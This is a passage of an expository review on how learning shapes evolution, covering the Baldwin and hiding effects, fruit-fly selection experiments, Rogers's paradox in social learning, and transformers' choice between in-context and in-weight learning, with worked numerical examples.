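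| Favoured fruit | At the start | After 23 generations without learning | After 23 generations with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pineapple | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Orange | 58% | 72% | 66% |

Learning sped up inherited change for pineapple and slowed it for orange. The condition then implies that the gain from learning rose with inborn preference for pineapple and fell with inborn preference for orange. Paenke and colleagues suggest that flies with a middling preference gain most, since a fly that strongly prefers the wrong fruit rarely tries the other, and one that already prefers the right fruit has little left to learn. Their simulation reproduced the pattern, but they had built in a gain curve with this shape and tuned its steepness, so the match shows only that the explanation is possible. Mery and Kawecki discuss several other explanations.

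Applying the condition to the chess controllers would require testing many of them with learning on and off, but the paper did this for only two. The diplomat had far higher agreement without learning than the fighter and gained from learning, whereas the fighter mostly lost. This would be consistent with the gain from learning rising with agreement without learning, which should speed up selection. However, two controllers chosen for being extreme are not enough to establish that trend.

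### How learning hides inherited differences

Learning slows selection most when poor starters can catch up. Paenke and colleagues illustrate this with Papaj's simulation of insects adapting to a new host plant. Each insect inherits a response x between 0 and 1, where 1 is best. Each trial closes about 6% of the remaining gap between its response and 1, so after t trials the response is 1 − (1 − x)e^(−0.06t). Fitness is 1 − (1 − m)², where m is the average response over the insect's life. These formulas give the following values for a poor starter and a better one.

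| Trials in a lifetime | Fitness at x = 0.2 | Fitness at x = 0.6 | Advantage of the better starter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.360 | 0.840 | 133% |
| 10 | 0.638 | 0.910 | 43% |
| 100 | 0.982 | 0.996 | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.9998 | 0.99996 | 0.01% |

This is the *hiding effect*, named in Giles Mayley's work in the 1990s. Learning makes different genotypes perform alike, so selection cannot favor one over another. Assuming that learning has finished would remove selection on x. This is a good approximation for lives of 1,000 trials, but for lives of 10 trials it misses a 43% advantage. A company that compares two models only after both have adapted for months could likewise miss a large difference in their initial performance.

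Mayley also studied the cost of learning, which can make the hidden differences visible again. The table already includes part of this cost, because an insect that starts badly responds badly in its early trials. Learning can also reduce fitness directly. Suppose each insect in the 100-trial case loses 0.2 of fitness for every unit of response it has to learn. The better starter has less to learn, so its advantage rises from 1.4% to about 11%. If every insect instead loses a flat 0.2 for being able to learn, the advantage rises only to 1.7%. The cost therefore weakens the hiding effect much more when it grows with the amount learned.

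A flat cost of learning mostly selects against learning itself. In the simulations of *Emergence of phenotypic plasticity through epigenetic mechanisms*, populations evolved less plasticity when its cost was higher. It is uncertain how often animals incur such a cost. *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against* notes that modellers have long assumed one, while measurements have found none for the vast majority of traits analysed. However, inaccurate environmental cues can create an equivalent trade-off because they sometimes lead a plastic animal to adjust in the wrong direction.

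Lauren Ancel argued in 2000 that biologists had been too quick to assume that plasticity speeds up evolution. According to the review *Phenotypic Plasticity and Selection*, her results depended heavily on where a population started and on how fitness varied with the trait, but in most of her simulations plasticity slowed evolution towards the best form. Plasticity with a small fitness penalty protected inferior types from selection, while plasticity with a large one gave little advantage. Where plasticity sped up evolution, plastic individuals were often less fit than fixed ones, so selection would tend to remove the plasticity before it could help.

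Hinton and Nowlan's result is compatible with this, because their fitness landscape had no slope without learning. Ancel's argument is strongest where fitness already rises towards the best form, since learning may then flatten the slope.

### Learners that evolve towards a different genotype

The gain condition and the hiding effect concern how fast a population evolves, but learning can also change where it ends up. In *How intelligence can change the course of evolution*, Bennati, Aguilar and Helbing (2017) simulated agents that search a grid for two kinds of food, which take turns being more abundant as the seasons change. Each agent inherits an *aptitude* between 0 and 1. Agents at one extreme are good at gathering the first food and poor at gathering the second, and agents at the other extreme are the reverse. An agent's *skill* starts equal to its aptitude. Learners shift their skill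 each time they gather food successfully, while non-learners keep the skill they were born with. Offspring inherit the parent's aptitude with small mutations and none of the learned skill.

With short seasons, the non-learners split into two halves, each specialised in one food, while the learners evolved a middling aptitude from which they could move either way. Learning always pulled skill towards the food in season, so the inherited aptitude had moved to a value that learning itself did not favour. The paper calls this the *Baldwin veering effect*. The expanded version, *How learning can change the course of evolution* (Aguilar, Bennati and Helbing, 2019), reports 300 simulations of each scenario. When seasons were long, selection had time to catch up with the change, so the learners' aptitude followed the food in season.

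A small formula shows why learning speed matters. Let a be the aptitude and δ the distance that learning can move the skill, which is larger when learning is fast or seasons are long. If the two foods are equally common and the chance of success is the square of the skill, an agent's fitness is

W = ½ min(1, a + δ)² + ½ min(1, 1 − a + δ)².

| Reach of learning, δ | Best inherited aptitude | Fitness at that aptitude |
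|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | anything from 0.2 to 0.8 | 1.00 |

As learning reaches further, the two best aptitudes move inwards until they meet in the middle. Beyond that point, a widening range of aptitudes does equally well, which is the hiding effect again. Aguilar and colleagues argue that populations would not evolve such a range, because the extra plasticity lowers fitness. That holds only if the reach of learning can evolve. If fast learning or long seasons fix it from outside, every agent loses the same amount of fitness, and the aptitudes in that range remain equally good.

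The redirection also depends on how skill is converted into fitness, not only on how fast agents learn relative to the seasons, as the paper claims. Squaring the skill rewards specialists. If fitness rewarded generalists instead, for example by taking the square root, non-learners would also evolve a middling aptitude and learning would not redirect evolution, as the paper's supplementary results show. The formula also averages over the seasons, so it cannot reproduce the long-season runs in which aptitude follows the food.

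The effect of learning also depends on what agents can learn. In the same simulations, agents that learned only how to move and when to eat evolved a suitable aptitude faster than non-learners. Agents that could also learn the skill evolved the aptitude more slowly, because their success no longer depended directly on their inborn aptitude.

### Evolved layers and learned layers

The chess controllers and the foragers keep learned changes out of what offspring inherit. A system can combine evolution with learning and still fail to do this. Ge and Cheng (2026), in *Neuroevolution Arena*, simulated up to 10,000 cells on a grid, where each cell has its own neural network and competes for space and energy. One layer of the network handles perception, and the layers after it choose an action. Ge and Cheng compared three arrangements, in which

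- mutation and crossover change all the layers;
- mutation and crossover change the perception layer, and learning from reward changes the rest;
- learning changes all the layers, although cells still reproduce and face selection.

The researchers trained each arrangement with a small and a wide network for 50,000 generations, three times each, and saved the weights of one elite cell from each of the 18 runs. Then they switched off learning and mutation and had the saved networks compete.

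Among the small networks, the split arrangement reached the highest training fitness, 335,000, compared with 299,000 for full learning and 150,000 for pure evolution. But the small, purely evolved network did best in the contests, winning 11 of its 15 comparisons, while the wide, purely evolved network won 2. The order of the three arrangements among the wide networks was the reverse of the order among the small ones. Only four of the fifteen pairings had the same winner in all three runs, so Ge and Cheng do not rank the arrangements. A test of recovery after a disaster did not distinguish them either, because no population recovered to the required size.

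Although the split arrangement, with evolution shaping one part of the network and learning another, resembles a Baldwin effect, Ge and Cheng warn that it doesn't demonstrate one. When two cells mate, their offspring receives an average of the parents' weights in the inner decision layers, including whatever the parents learned, which is closer to Lamarckian inheritance. The program also pools experience and applies the average update to all living cells of the same type, so a cell's weights change through the experience of others. Learning was switched off during the contests, so they could not measure adaptation. Ge and Cheng say a real test would have to vary which layers learn and when, and measure adaptation while learning is running.

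In *Evolving Self-Taught Neural Networks*, Le (2019) simulated foragers that each have two networks, one that acts and one that produces target outputs for the first to learn from. Offspring inherit the starting weights of both networks but nothing their parents learned. Foragers that could both evolve and teach themselves did better than foragers that could do only one. The teaching network affects behaviour only through learning, so selection can act on its weights only in a population that learns.

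## Fruit flies bred in predictable and unpredictable conditions

Programmers gave most of the simulated populations described so far the ability to learn. An animal species has to evolve that ability, and learning takes time and energy and leads to mistakes. Biologists therefore ask when selection favours an individual that learns over one with a fixed response.

In 1991 the behavioural ecologist David Stephens gave an influential account of when learning is useful. As Bergman and Feldman summarise it in *On the Evolution of Learning* (1994), learning helps with events that change between generations but are regular within one. If conditions never change, a fixed response can be right from birth, and a learner only spends extra effort finding it. If conditions are so erratic that experience is no guide to what comes next, the effort spent on learning is wasted.

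### Why shared bad years count

In a constructed example, one of two choices is right in each generation. An individual that chooses correctly leaves 2 offspring, and one that chooses wrongly leaves 1. A fixed type always makes the same choice, which is right in 80% of generations. Each learner works out the choice for itself and has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the other learners.

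Both types average 1.8 offspring. But growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so the long-run result depends on the *geometric mean*, the constant rate that would produce the same total growth. In five typical generations, the fixed type doubles four times and stays the same size once, so one individual becomes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 16. Its growth rate is 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.74 per generation. In a large population of learners, about 80% are right in every generation, so their number grows by a factor of 1.8 per generation, and one learner has an average of 18.9 descendants after five generations. If the two types start in equal numbers and learning doesn't reduce offspring, there are about 28 learners for every fixed individual after 100 generations. Learners still grow faster if learning reduces their offspring by less than about 3%, because 1.74 is about 97% of 1.8.

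The fixed type loses because its members all fail in the same generation. Learners make just as many mistakes, but in any one generation four in five of them are right and make up for the rest. If a misleading cue fooled every learner at once, their growth would also fall to 1.74, and they would lose if learning reduced their growth even slightly. Copies of one released AI model are like the fixed type, because a bad habit in the weights is wrong in every copy at the same time.

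Learning is more valuable when bad generations are harsher. If individuals that chose wrongly left only half an offspring on average, selection would favor learning as long as it reduced fitness by less than about 11%. If they left none, the fixed type would die out in its first bad generation.

Varying the two percentages reproduces Stephens's conditions. When the best choice is unpredictable, the strongest competitor that doesn't learn is a genotype that gives half its offspring one preference and half the other, which biologists call *bet-hedging*. Half of the offspring have the right preference whatever happens, so the genotype grows by a factor of 1.5 per generation, compared with 1.41 for a genotype with a single fixed preference.

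| Generations in which the usual choice is right | Chance that a learner is right | Growth of the best non-learner | Growth of learners, before costs | Learning wins if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 2.00 | 1.80 | never wins |
| 80% | 80% | 1.74 | 1.80 | 3% |
| 50% | 80% | 1.50 | 1.80 | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 | never wins |

### Separating two kinds of change

The table varies two things that "change" can mean: how often the best choice differs between generations and how well experience predicts that choice. Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, tested these separately on fruit flies by varying the fixity of the best action (how far a fly could rely on an inborn preference) and the reliability of experience as a guide to it.

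The flies were bred for 30 generations under different combinations of fixity (how constant the best action is) and reliability (how well experience predicts the best action). According to Aimee Dunlap's doctoral thesis, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), the interaction between the two determined when learning evolved and when non-learning did. This agrees with the theory, in which selection favours learning only when the best action varies and experience is reliable.

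Reliability also affected which cues the flies learned about more easily. In a second experiment, Dunlap and Stephens (2014, *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*) varied the reliability of smells and colours separately. After 40 generations, flies from populations where smell had been the reliable cue learned better about smells than about colours, and flies from populations with reliable colours did the reverse. A single measure of learning ability would have missed this effect of selection.

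The fruit fly experiments are among the few direct tests of the principle, which researchers have also tested on transformers, the neural networks behind current language models. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, explain that change means very different things in different models and is hard to measure or control in many animals. According to Cognition on the Wing, the website of Dunlap's laboratory, the evolved fly populations died out when the laboratory shut during the pandemic, so nobody can test them again.

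### Breeding flies that learn better

Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, created conditions much like those Stephens described. In each generation, 150 flies from each population had nine hours in the dark to lay eggs on two dishes, one made with orange juice and one with pineapple juice. For the first three hours, one dish contained bitter quinine, and the flies laid less than 2% of their eggs there. The researchers then supplied fresh dishes without quinine and bred the next generation only from eggs laid in the last three hours on the fruit that had not been bitter. The bitter fruit was pineapple in odd-numbered generations and orange in even-numbered ones, so a fly could learn which fruit to choose but could not inherit the right preference.

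Although the eight control populations were never exposed to quinine, the researchers still bred them from eggs laid on orange in odd-numbered generations and on pineapple in even-numbered ones. The best choice therefore alternated for them too, but nothing in their experience indicated which fruit it was. They were in effect a test of Stephens's case in which experience is no guide.

This setup strongly favours learning. If a non-learning type always lays a share p of its eggs on orange, its growth over two generations is proportional to p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25, when p is one half. A type that lays only on orange leaves no offspring in every second generation. For a learner that puts 60% of its eggs on the right fruit each time, the figure is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The learner could therefore lay a sixth fewer eggs than the best non-learner and still grow as fast.

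From about generation 15, the eight experimental populations clearly avoided the fruit that had been bitter several hours earlier. According to the published paper, the experiment ran for 51 generations, with a few interruptions. Mery's doctoral thesis, *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003), reports that accidental insecticide poisoning at generation 27 destroyed one experimental and one control population, and that the researchers suspended selection for five generations to let the others recover.

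Mery and Kawecki found no evidence that the experimental flies had developed a keener sense of taste or a better ability to tell the fruits apart, either of which could have improved their results without better learning. These flies learned faster, remembered longer, and also did better in tests on new media. The control flies still learned about as poorly as their ancestors.

Other selection experiments have had mixed results. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* describes parasitic wasps that laid eggs on a yellow or a blue background. The researchers bred only from wasps that chose the same colour again a day later. Learning improved significantly within ten generations, while unselected lines showed no consistent change. *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory* (Hamlin, Baumann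 and colleagues, 2025) describes fruit flies bred for ten generations from those that passed tests of learning and memory in a maze. Neither ability changed, but the flies' climbing, which the task also required, did. Selection can act on any trait that helps an animal pass the test, so a rising pass rate is not enough to show that learning has evolved.

### Learning in conditions that stay the same

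Mery and Kawecki also ran the experiment described in the previous section, in which one fruit was always the right choice. The populations that could use quinine as a cue evolved better learning, even though by Stephens's reasoning they should not have, because an inborn preference can guide the same choice with fewer resources.

The likely reason is that the inborn preference was far from complete. Even the flies bred for orange, which had the stronger preference, laid only 72% of their eggs on the right fruit after 23 generations without a cue. With the payoffs in the constructed example, a type that is right 72% of the time grows at 1.72, while a learner that is right 80% of the time grows at 1.80, before subtracting any growth lost to learning. Learning is therefore an advantage until the inborn preference catches up. The first row of the table compares learners with a fixed type that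 is already perfect, which may not exist yet in a real population.

### What better learning costs

If learning had no drawbacks, every species with something to learn would keep getting better at it. Mery and Kawecki measured several drawbacks in their fast-learning flies. One, reported in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003), was that the flies' larvae competed less well than larvae from the control lines. This disadvantage affects a larva whether or not it learns anything as an adult, so it works like the flat cost of learning in the previous section. Mery notes that breeding directly for a learning score can spread harmful genes that happen to be linked to the useful ones. In his design, flies with such genes would leave fewer offspring, so the larvae's weakness as competitors more likely comes from the learning ability itself.

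Using the ability to learn can also lower a fly's fitness. In *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) trained half the flies from each of five fast-learning lines and five unselected lines for 24 days. The fruit made bitter with quinine changed every day, so the flies had to reverse what they had learned the day before. The other half lived in the same conditions without quinine.

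The fast learners improved until about day 12, and then their learning declined. From about the same day, they also laid progressively fewer eggs than untrained flies from the same lines. The unselected lines, which learned almost nothing, had no such drop in egg-laying. About 70% of the flies survived in every group, so the drop was not just a result of more deaths. Ageing didn't explain the decline in learning, since flies of the same lines and age that had lived on standard food still learned as well as before.

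The experiment does not show why learning harmed the flies. Mery and Kawecki suggest that learning may use energy, or that accumulated memories may have interfered with the flies' choice of where to lay eggs. Interference would come from contradictory lessons, so it might not arise if a fly learned one lesson and kept it. The flies also had little food overnight, and trade-offs are easier to detect when animals are short of resources. Whatever the cause, Mery concludes that very frequent change within a lifetime may select against learning, even though change between generations favours it.

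The trade-off also extends to lifespan. In *Learning ability and longevity*, Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) found that flies from long-lived lines learned almost 40% less well early in life than ordinary flies, although the difference disappeared with age. Flies from the fast-learning lines also died younger. Other researchers have found poorer learning in flies that evolved to tolerate malnutrition as larvae. These experiments are some of the better evidence that plasticity has disadvantages, which studies of other traits have rarely found. They don't give a single percentage to compare with the 3% in the constructed example, because each measured a different part of a fly's reproductive success under different conditions.

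### When learners copy one another

Social learning lets an individual avoid much of this burden by copying someone who has already learned. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that a population in which some members copy others can end up no better off than one in which everyone learns alone. This result is called *Rogers's paradox* because copying seems clearly advantageous.

A second constructed example shows why. Suppose that the best choice flips in one generation in ten. Individual learners are right 80% of the time, but learning reduces their offspring by 5%, so their numbers grow by a factor of 1.8 × 0.95 = 1.71 per generation. Copiers adopt the choice of a random member of the previous generation, which doesn't reduce their offspring. While copiers are rare, nearly everyone they copy is an individual learner, so they are right 80% of the time in nine generations out of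 ten and 20% of the time in the generation after a flip. Their numbers grow by an average factor of 1.8^0.9 × 1.2^0.1, or about 1.73, per generation. This is more than 1.71, so copying spreads.

As copying spreads, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, and outdated choices persist longer after each flip. The copiers' growth rate falls until it matches the individual learners' rate of 1.71, and then copying stops spreading. The individual learners' rate hasn't changed, because their payoff doesn't depend on how many copiers there are. The whole population therefore grows at the same rate as before anyone copied.

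*Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* reproduces the paradox in a game where agents look for good options among many whose payoffs keep changing, so the argument does not depend on these numbers. Copying is never worthwhile in this game unless copiers find good options more easily than agents searching alone. Even then, the copiers' payoff falls towards zero as they replace the agents that search.

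Rogers's copiers are unrealistically simple because they never check whether the copied choice works. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* explains that copying raises average fitness only if it reduces the fitness lost to individual learning or makes that learning more accurate. Adding age groups to Rogers's model, so that the young can learn from the old, does not remove the paradox. A known solution is *critical social learning*, proposed by Magnus Enquist and colleagues, in which an individual copies first and learns for itself only if the result is unsatisfactory.

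Suppose everyone in the constructed example learns this way and can recognise a wrong choice before it reduces their number of offspring. After a long stable period, nearly everyone is right. When the best choice flips, every copied choice is wrong, so everyone has to learn alone and growth falls to 1.71. In the next generation, 80% copy a correct choice without losing any offspring to learning, and the rest learn alone, so growth rises to 1.94. One generation later it is 1.99. The population grows as slowly as the individual learners only in the generation after a flip, and faster the rest of the time.

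How much social learning helps also depends on the learners' capacity. In simulations from *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, selection for social learning was strongest among agents of intermediate capacity and was stronger in more complex environments. Social learning was harmful for some combinations of capacity and complexity.

### People inside evolutionary simulations

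Models of copying rely on assumptions about how learners behave. In *Simulating cultural and biological evolution through large-scale online experiments*, Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths replaced the simulated learners with people but used artificial genes and selection. Each participant received genes that changed the task, and the participant's score affected how likely those genes were to pass to the next generation.

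In a test of Rogers's model, 1,600 participants took part in 125 simulations, each with 40 generations of 40 agents. Some participants saw a screen of blue and yellow dots for one second and judged which colour was more common. Others saw only the answer of someone from the previous generation. The colours swapped every ten generations without the participants' knowledge. After ten stable generations, 70% of agents were copiers on average, compared with 61% two generations after a swap. Copying was more common when the dots were hard to judge, because individual learners then made more mistakes.

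Morgan and colleagues then told participants that the colours could swap, and let some copiers see the answers of the whole previous generation. The researchers expected people to allow for the risk of a swap. People who saw one answer did, and chose the opposite 33% of the time, compared with 3.7% among those who didn't know about the swaps. People who saw all 40 answers went against the majority only 8.3% of the time. Copying was therefore more common in stable periods but collapsed further after a swap.

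| What copiers saw | Share of copiers before a swap | Share after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from the previous generation | 47% | 34% |
| All 40 answers | 74% | 28% |

In another experiment, which tested the Baldwin effect, 2,400 participants sorted eight imaginary creatures into two categories. Each agent had eight genes, one per creature, and the helpful version of a gene corrected any mistake about its creature. Mutation produced the helpful version a quarter of the time, so without selection its share would settle at about 25%.

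| Rule that participants had to learn | Accuracy without help from genes | Share of helpful genes after 40 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on one feature | 99% | 28% |
| Depends on two features | 89% | 42% |
| Depends on three features, with two exceptions | 85% | 60% |

For the easiest rule, the share of helpful genes was close to what mutation alone would produce, another case of the hiding effect. For the hardest rule, the share was highest for the two exceptional creatures, at 76%, compared with 55% for the others. Genes therefore took over the parts of the task that people found hardest to learn.

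Morgan and colleagues also tested whether learning can evolve when conditions change many times within a lifetime, although Stephens's principle suggests this is unlikely. Participants searched for treasure in one of ten places in each of several countries. One gene set how many places they could check before choosing, and another set how long they could recognise a country they had visited. When the treasure stayed in the same place, the first gene evolved to allow about 9 checks if memory could also evolve, and about 4 if it could not.

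In the last version, the treasure had a 40% chance of moving after every trial. A model in which agents always checked as many places as their gene specified, and relied entirely on memory in familiar countries, predicted that neither learning nor memory would evolve, but with human participants both evolved. The learning gene again reached about 9 places, though it now set only the maximum number a person could check, and memory reached about three trials. People could look first where the treasure had last been and search elsewhere if it had moved.

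## Transformers that answer from context or from weights

A transformer can work out an answer from examples in its prompt (*in-context learning*) or rely on what training has stored in its weights (*in-weight learning*). *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) compares in-context learning to plasticity and in-weight learning to evolution. A water flea that detects a predator's chemicals grows a protective helmet, while a flea with the same genes in safe water does not. Likewise, a transformer with fixed weights gives different answers to different prompts. Ku and colleagues tested whether Stephens's conditions for learning in animals also predict which of the two strategies a transformer adopts.

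### Two tasks with adjustable stability

In the *sinusoid* task, the network sees ten points from a wave, f(x) = A sin(x + φ), and predicts the wave's height at another position. The researchers made the cues less reliable by adding random noise to the ten points. They controlled stability through the rule by which the wave changes between training steps,

θₜ = αθₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)θ̃ₜ,

where θ stands for the pair (A, φ) and θ̃ is a new random pair. At α = 0 every step brings a new wave, and at α = 1 the wave never changes.

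The *Omniglot* task uses images of 1,623 handwritten characters, each with a hidden label of 0 or 1. The prompt shows two labelled characters and then an image to label. One of the two examples always shows the same character as that image, so the network can either copy the label from the prompt or recall it from its weights. Each label in the prompt is correct with probability ρ, which ranged from 0.5 (uninformative) to 1. Each hidden label stays the same from one training step to the next with probability γ, and stability is α = 2γ − 1. At α = 0.95, a label has a 2.5% chance of flipping at each step.

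The network was a small transformer with four layers. Ku and colleagues trained it for 50,000 steps of 128 prompts each, at 132 combinations of stability and reliability per task, with three random starts for each combination. To see which strategy a network preferred, they gave it prompts whose examples came from an unrelated task, so that context and weights implied different answers. If E_ICL is the network's error against the answer that the prompt implies, and E_IWL its error against the answer that the current training task implies, the preference score is

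S_ICL = E_IWL / (E_ICL + E_IWL).

A network with errors of 0.1 against the prompt's answer and 0.9 against the stored answer scores 0.9, which means it relies mostly on context. A score near 0 means it relies on its weights. Scores near 0.5 are harder to interpret, since a network that matches neither answer can also score about 0.5.

### Stable tasks go into the weights

In both tasks the preference for context fell steeply as α approached 1. One paragraph heading in the paper reverses this, but the text below it, the graphs and the slides of Ku and colleagues all show that stable environments favour answering from weights. The networks relied on context when the task kept changing and the cues were reliable. In Omniglot, cue reliability largely determined whether the networks used context or weights at every stability below 0.95.

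A rough calculation shows why memory helps only when α is close to 1. With 128 queries per step, each character comes up about once every 13 steps. At α = 0.95, the label from its last appearance is right only about 76% of the time, so a moderately reliable prompt is more accurate. At α = 0.999, that label is right over 99% of the time.

The sinusoid result is harder to interpret. Each new wave is a weighted average of the previous wave and a random one, so a high α makes successive waves more similar but also reduces the variation across all the waves. At α = 0.8, amplitude and phase vary only a third as much as at α = 0. A network could then do fairly well by storing one typical wave, even though the wave is still changing.

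In one exception, the networks kept a strong preference for context even though the Omniglot labels never changed and the prompt was always right. Biologists would expect plasticity to disappear in such conditions if maintaining it has any disadvantage. Ku and colleagues suggest that keeping in-context learning may have almost no disadvantage for a transformer, or that storing 1,623 labels may be too hard.

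This can also be compared to the hiding effect, in which selection does little to favour an inborn skill that every animal learns easily. Training changes weights in response to error, and a network that always copies the right label from its prompt makes almost none, so there is little pressure to store the labels in its weights. If one prompt label in twenty is wrong, the remaining error pushes the labels into the weights.

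The exception may not be general. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), transformers also learned fixed Omniglot labels from prompts that always contained the queried character. Their in-context accuracy rose early, then gradually declined as in-weight learning improved. The results are not strictly comparable, because that experiment measured accuracy on new characters, while the preference score measures whether a model follows its context or its weights when they conflict.

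### The cheaper strategy comes first

The two tasks differed in which strategy appeared first.

| | Sinusoid | Omniglot |
|---|---|---|
| Answering from weights requires | storing one typical wave | memorising 1,623 labels |
| Answering from context requires | fitting a curve to ten points | matching an image and copying its label |
| Cheaper to learn | weights | context |
| Order during training | weights, then context (at α = 0.8) | context, then weights (at α = 1) |

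Ku and colleagues explain the order in which the two strategies appear by their *acquisition cost*. They trained networks in conditions where only one strategy works and added up the error over all 50,000 steps. For in-context learning, for example, the task changed constantly and the cues were perfect. A strategy that a network learns quickly has a low total. In-weight learning had the lower total for the sinusoid and in-context learning for Omniglot, which matches the order in which they appeared.

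This is a correlation across two tasks, so a further experiment directly changed the amount of training needed by cutting the number of Omniglot characters to as few as 100. If queries are spread evenly, a network needs about 12,900 prompts, or 100 training steps, to see each of 1,623 characters at least once, but only about 520 prompts, or four steps, for 100 characters. With stability at 0.999 and prompt labels 95% reliable, networks trained on the full set relied more on context throughout. Networks trained on 100 characters relied on their weights at first, with a score below 0.2, and later switched to context.

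The test supports the account of what comes first, but the later switch is puzzling because each label flipped only about once in 2,000 steps. At that rate, answering from the weights is more accurate than relying on a 95% reliable prompt only if the weights correct a flipped label within about 100 steps. The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, fell steadily after the first 1,000 steps. Late in training, the weights may have changed too slowly to correct labels in time, in which case the switch reflects the training schedule as much as the task.

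### Why in-context learning fades

Singh, Chan and colleagues reported in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) that in-context learning can emerge during training and then fade, which they call *transience*. Ku and colleagues compare this to genetic assimilation, which Conrad Waddington demonstrated in fruit flies. He exposed pupae to a heat shock, which gave some of them wings without the usual cross-veins, and bred only from those. Eventually the trait appeared without the shock. Similarly, a transformer can first read a label from the prompt and later produce it from its weights.

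Singh and colleagues attribute the fading of in-context learning to competition between the two strategies. In-context learning lasted longer when they used *weight decay*, which shrinks a network's weights slightly at every training step, only on the layers that process each position separately, where earlier work had located stored knowledge. Weight decay did not stop the fading when they used it only on the attention layers, which move information between positions. In a simplified model from *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024), in-context learning fades only if a similar penalty acts on the attention head that performs it, and only once the network has memorised enough. Weight decay thus penalises a transformer for keeping a skill that has stopped reducing error, so whether keeping plasticity carries a penalty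 depends partly on how the developer trains the model.

The amount and variety of training data also affect whether a transformer answers from context or from weights. In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024), a transformer trained on about a thousand Omniglot samples attended to the label in the context, while one trained on about a million attended to the query and no longer learned from context. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers to continue sequences of symbols, each generated by one of K sets of random rules. When K was small, the networks memorised the sets and never learned to infer a new one fully from context. At intermediate K, that ability appeared and then faded. Above a second threshold it lasted, apparently because the networks could not store so many sets.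 *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes another way to prevent fading, which is to put the same image in the context and the query.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, doubt that competition is needed to explain transience. They studied kernel regression, a method that compares inputs by a fixed measure of similarity and so cannot develop new internal circuits that might compete. Given examples from 16 training tasks, it learned the average task, then something close to a general method for new tasks, and finally the 16 tasks themselves. Its error on new tasks fell and then rose. In their account, the general method is a simplified version of the memorised solution that the model passes through on the way to memorising. Changing the statistics of the training tasks as the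 theory prescribes substantially delayed memorisation in transformers, which supports part of the theory. But the task was linear regression, and copying a label from a prompt may work differently.

If Turnbull and Simon are right, comparing transience to assimilation is misleading, because the network never has two separate processes, one of which replaces the other. Even on the competition account, the comparison is limited. In Waddington's experiment, the flies' response to heat determined which of them bred, so plasticity brought about the inherited change. Nobody has shown that in-context learning similarly helps a transformer store the same skill in its weights. Ku and colleagues leave this question, whether transformers have a Baldwin effect, to future work.

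### One network is not a population

Ku and colleagues claim only that the two systems solve a similar problem, not that they work by the same mechanism. Each of their runs trains one network, with no reproduction, competition between networks or copying of strategies, so the replicator equation does not apply. Gradient descent also uses the correct answer to each query to calculate how to change every weight. Selection works without that information and can only multiply variants that already exist.

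The statistical part of the result should carry over to successive releases, because it does not depend on how the weights change. Suppose a new model knows each supplier's date format at release, and each format has a 0.5% chance of changing in any month. After m months, the stored format is still right with probability 0.995^m. If a company's notes are right 90% of the time, they become the better source only after 21 months, which is longer than most recent models stay in service. If formats have a 5% chance of changing each month, the notes are better after about two months. So it makes sense to train slow-changing facts into a successor and leave fast-changing ones to its context.

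A developer that keeps training one lineage on consistent records may also produce models that give less weight to a correction in the prompt. The preference score measures this directly, because its test prompts contradict what the network has learned. For example, an agent that has seen a supplier use the American date order in every update might overlook a note that the supplier has switched.

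The timing in Ku's experiment would not carry over to released models, because the networks there changed at every step, while a released model is often frozen for a year or more as the world changes. The order in which the strategies appear may not carry over either, because a model trained from scratch goes through the early stages again, perhaps with different data and a different training schedule. Customers then choose among the finished models, a selection step that the experiment lacks.

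### When notes are enough

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington et al., 2026) examines whether a model already in use needs new weights when its tasks or the facts change. It compares eight ways of updating a language model, mostly on Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with about eight billion weights. Some methods rewrite the model's instructions or keep a playbook of notes, and others train the weights. One of the weight-training methods, *self-distillation*, also pulls the model towards its own earlier answers so that it forgets less.

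| What changed | Updating the text | Updating the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated tasks, one after another | Rewritten instructions quickly improved financial answers, but the gain almost vanished after the next task | Self-distillation ended at or above the starting level on all three |
| Facts on Wikipedia | Best scores on the changed facts, with losses on unchanged ones | Reinforcement learning improved on changed facts and kept unchanged ones fairly steady |
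| Company filings from 2015 to 2020, used to predict share prices | Accuracy on later years fell | Self-distillation reached about 62% on later years |
| Chains of three linked tasks in an email program | Notes raised success from 32.4% to 46.5%, with a larger model | Training on a stronger agent's successes raised it from zero to 40.0% |

The Wikipedia and filings rows broadly fit Ku's findings. Text worked well for changed facts that can be stated plainly, which are reliable cues. It failed for filings, whose link to share prices is so weak that a model has to combine many examples. But the 62% is weak evidence, because each year had only 50 test filings and the last comparison can cover only one later year. Random guessing would score 62% or more on 50 filings about 6% of the time.

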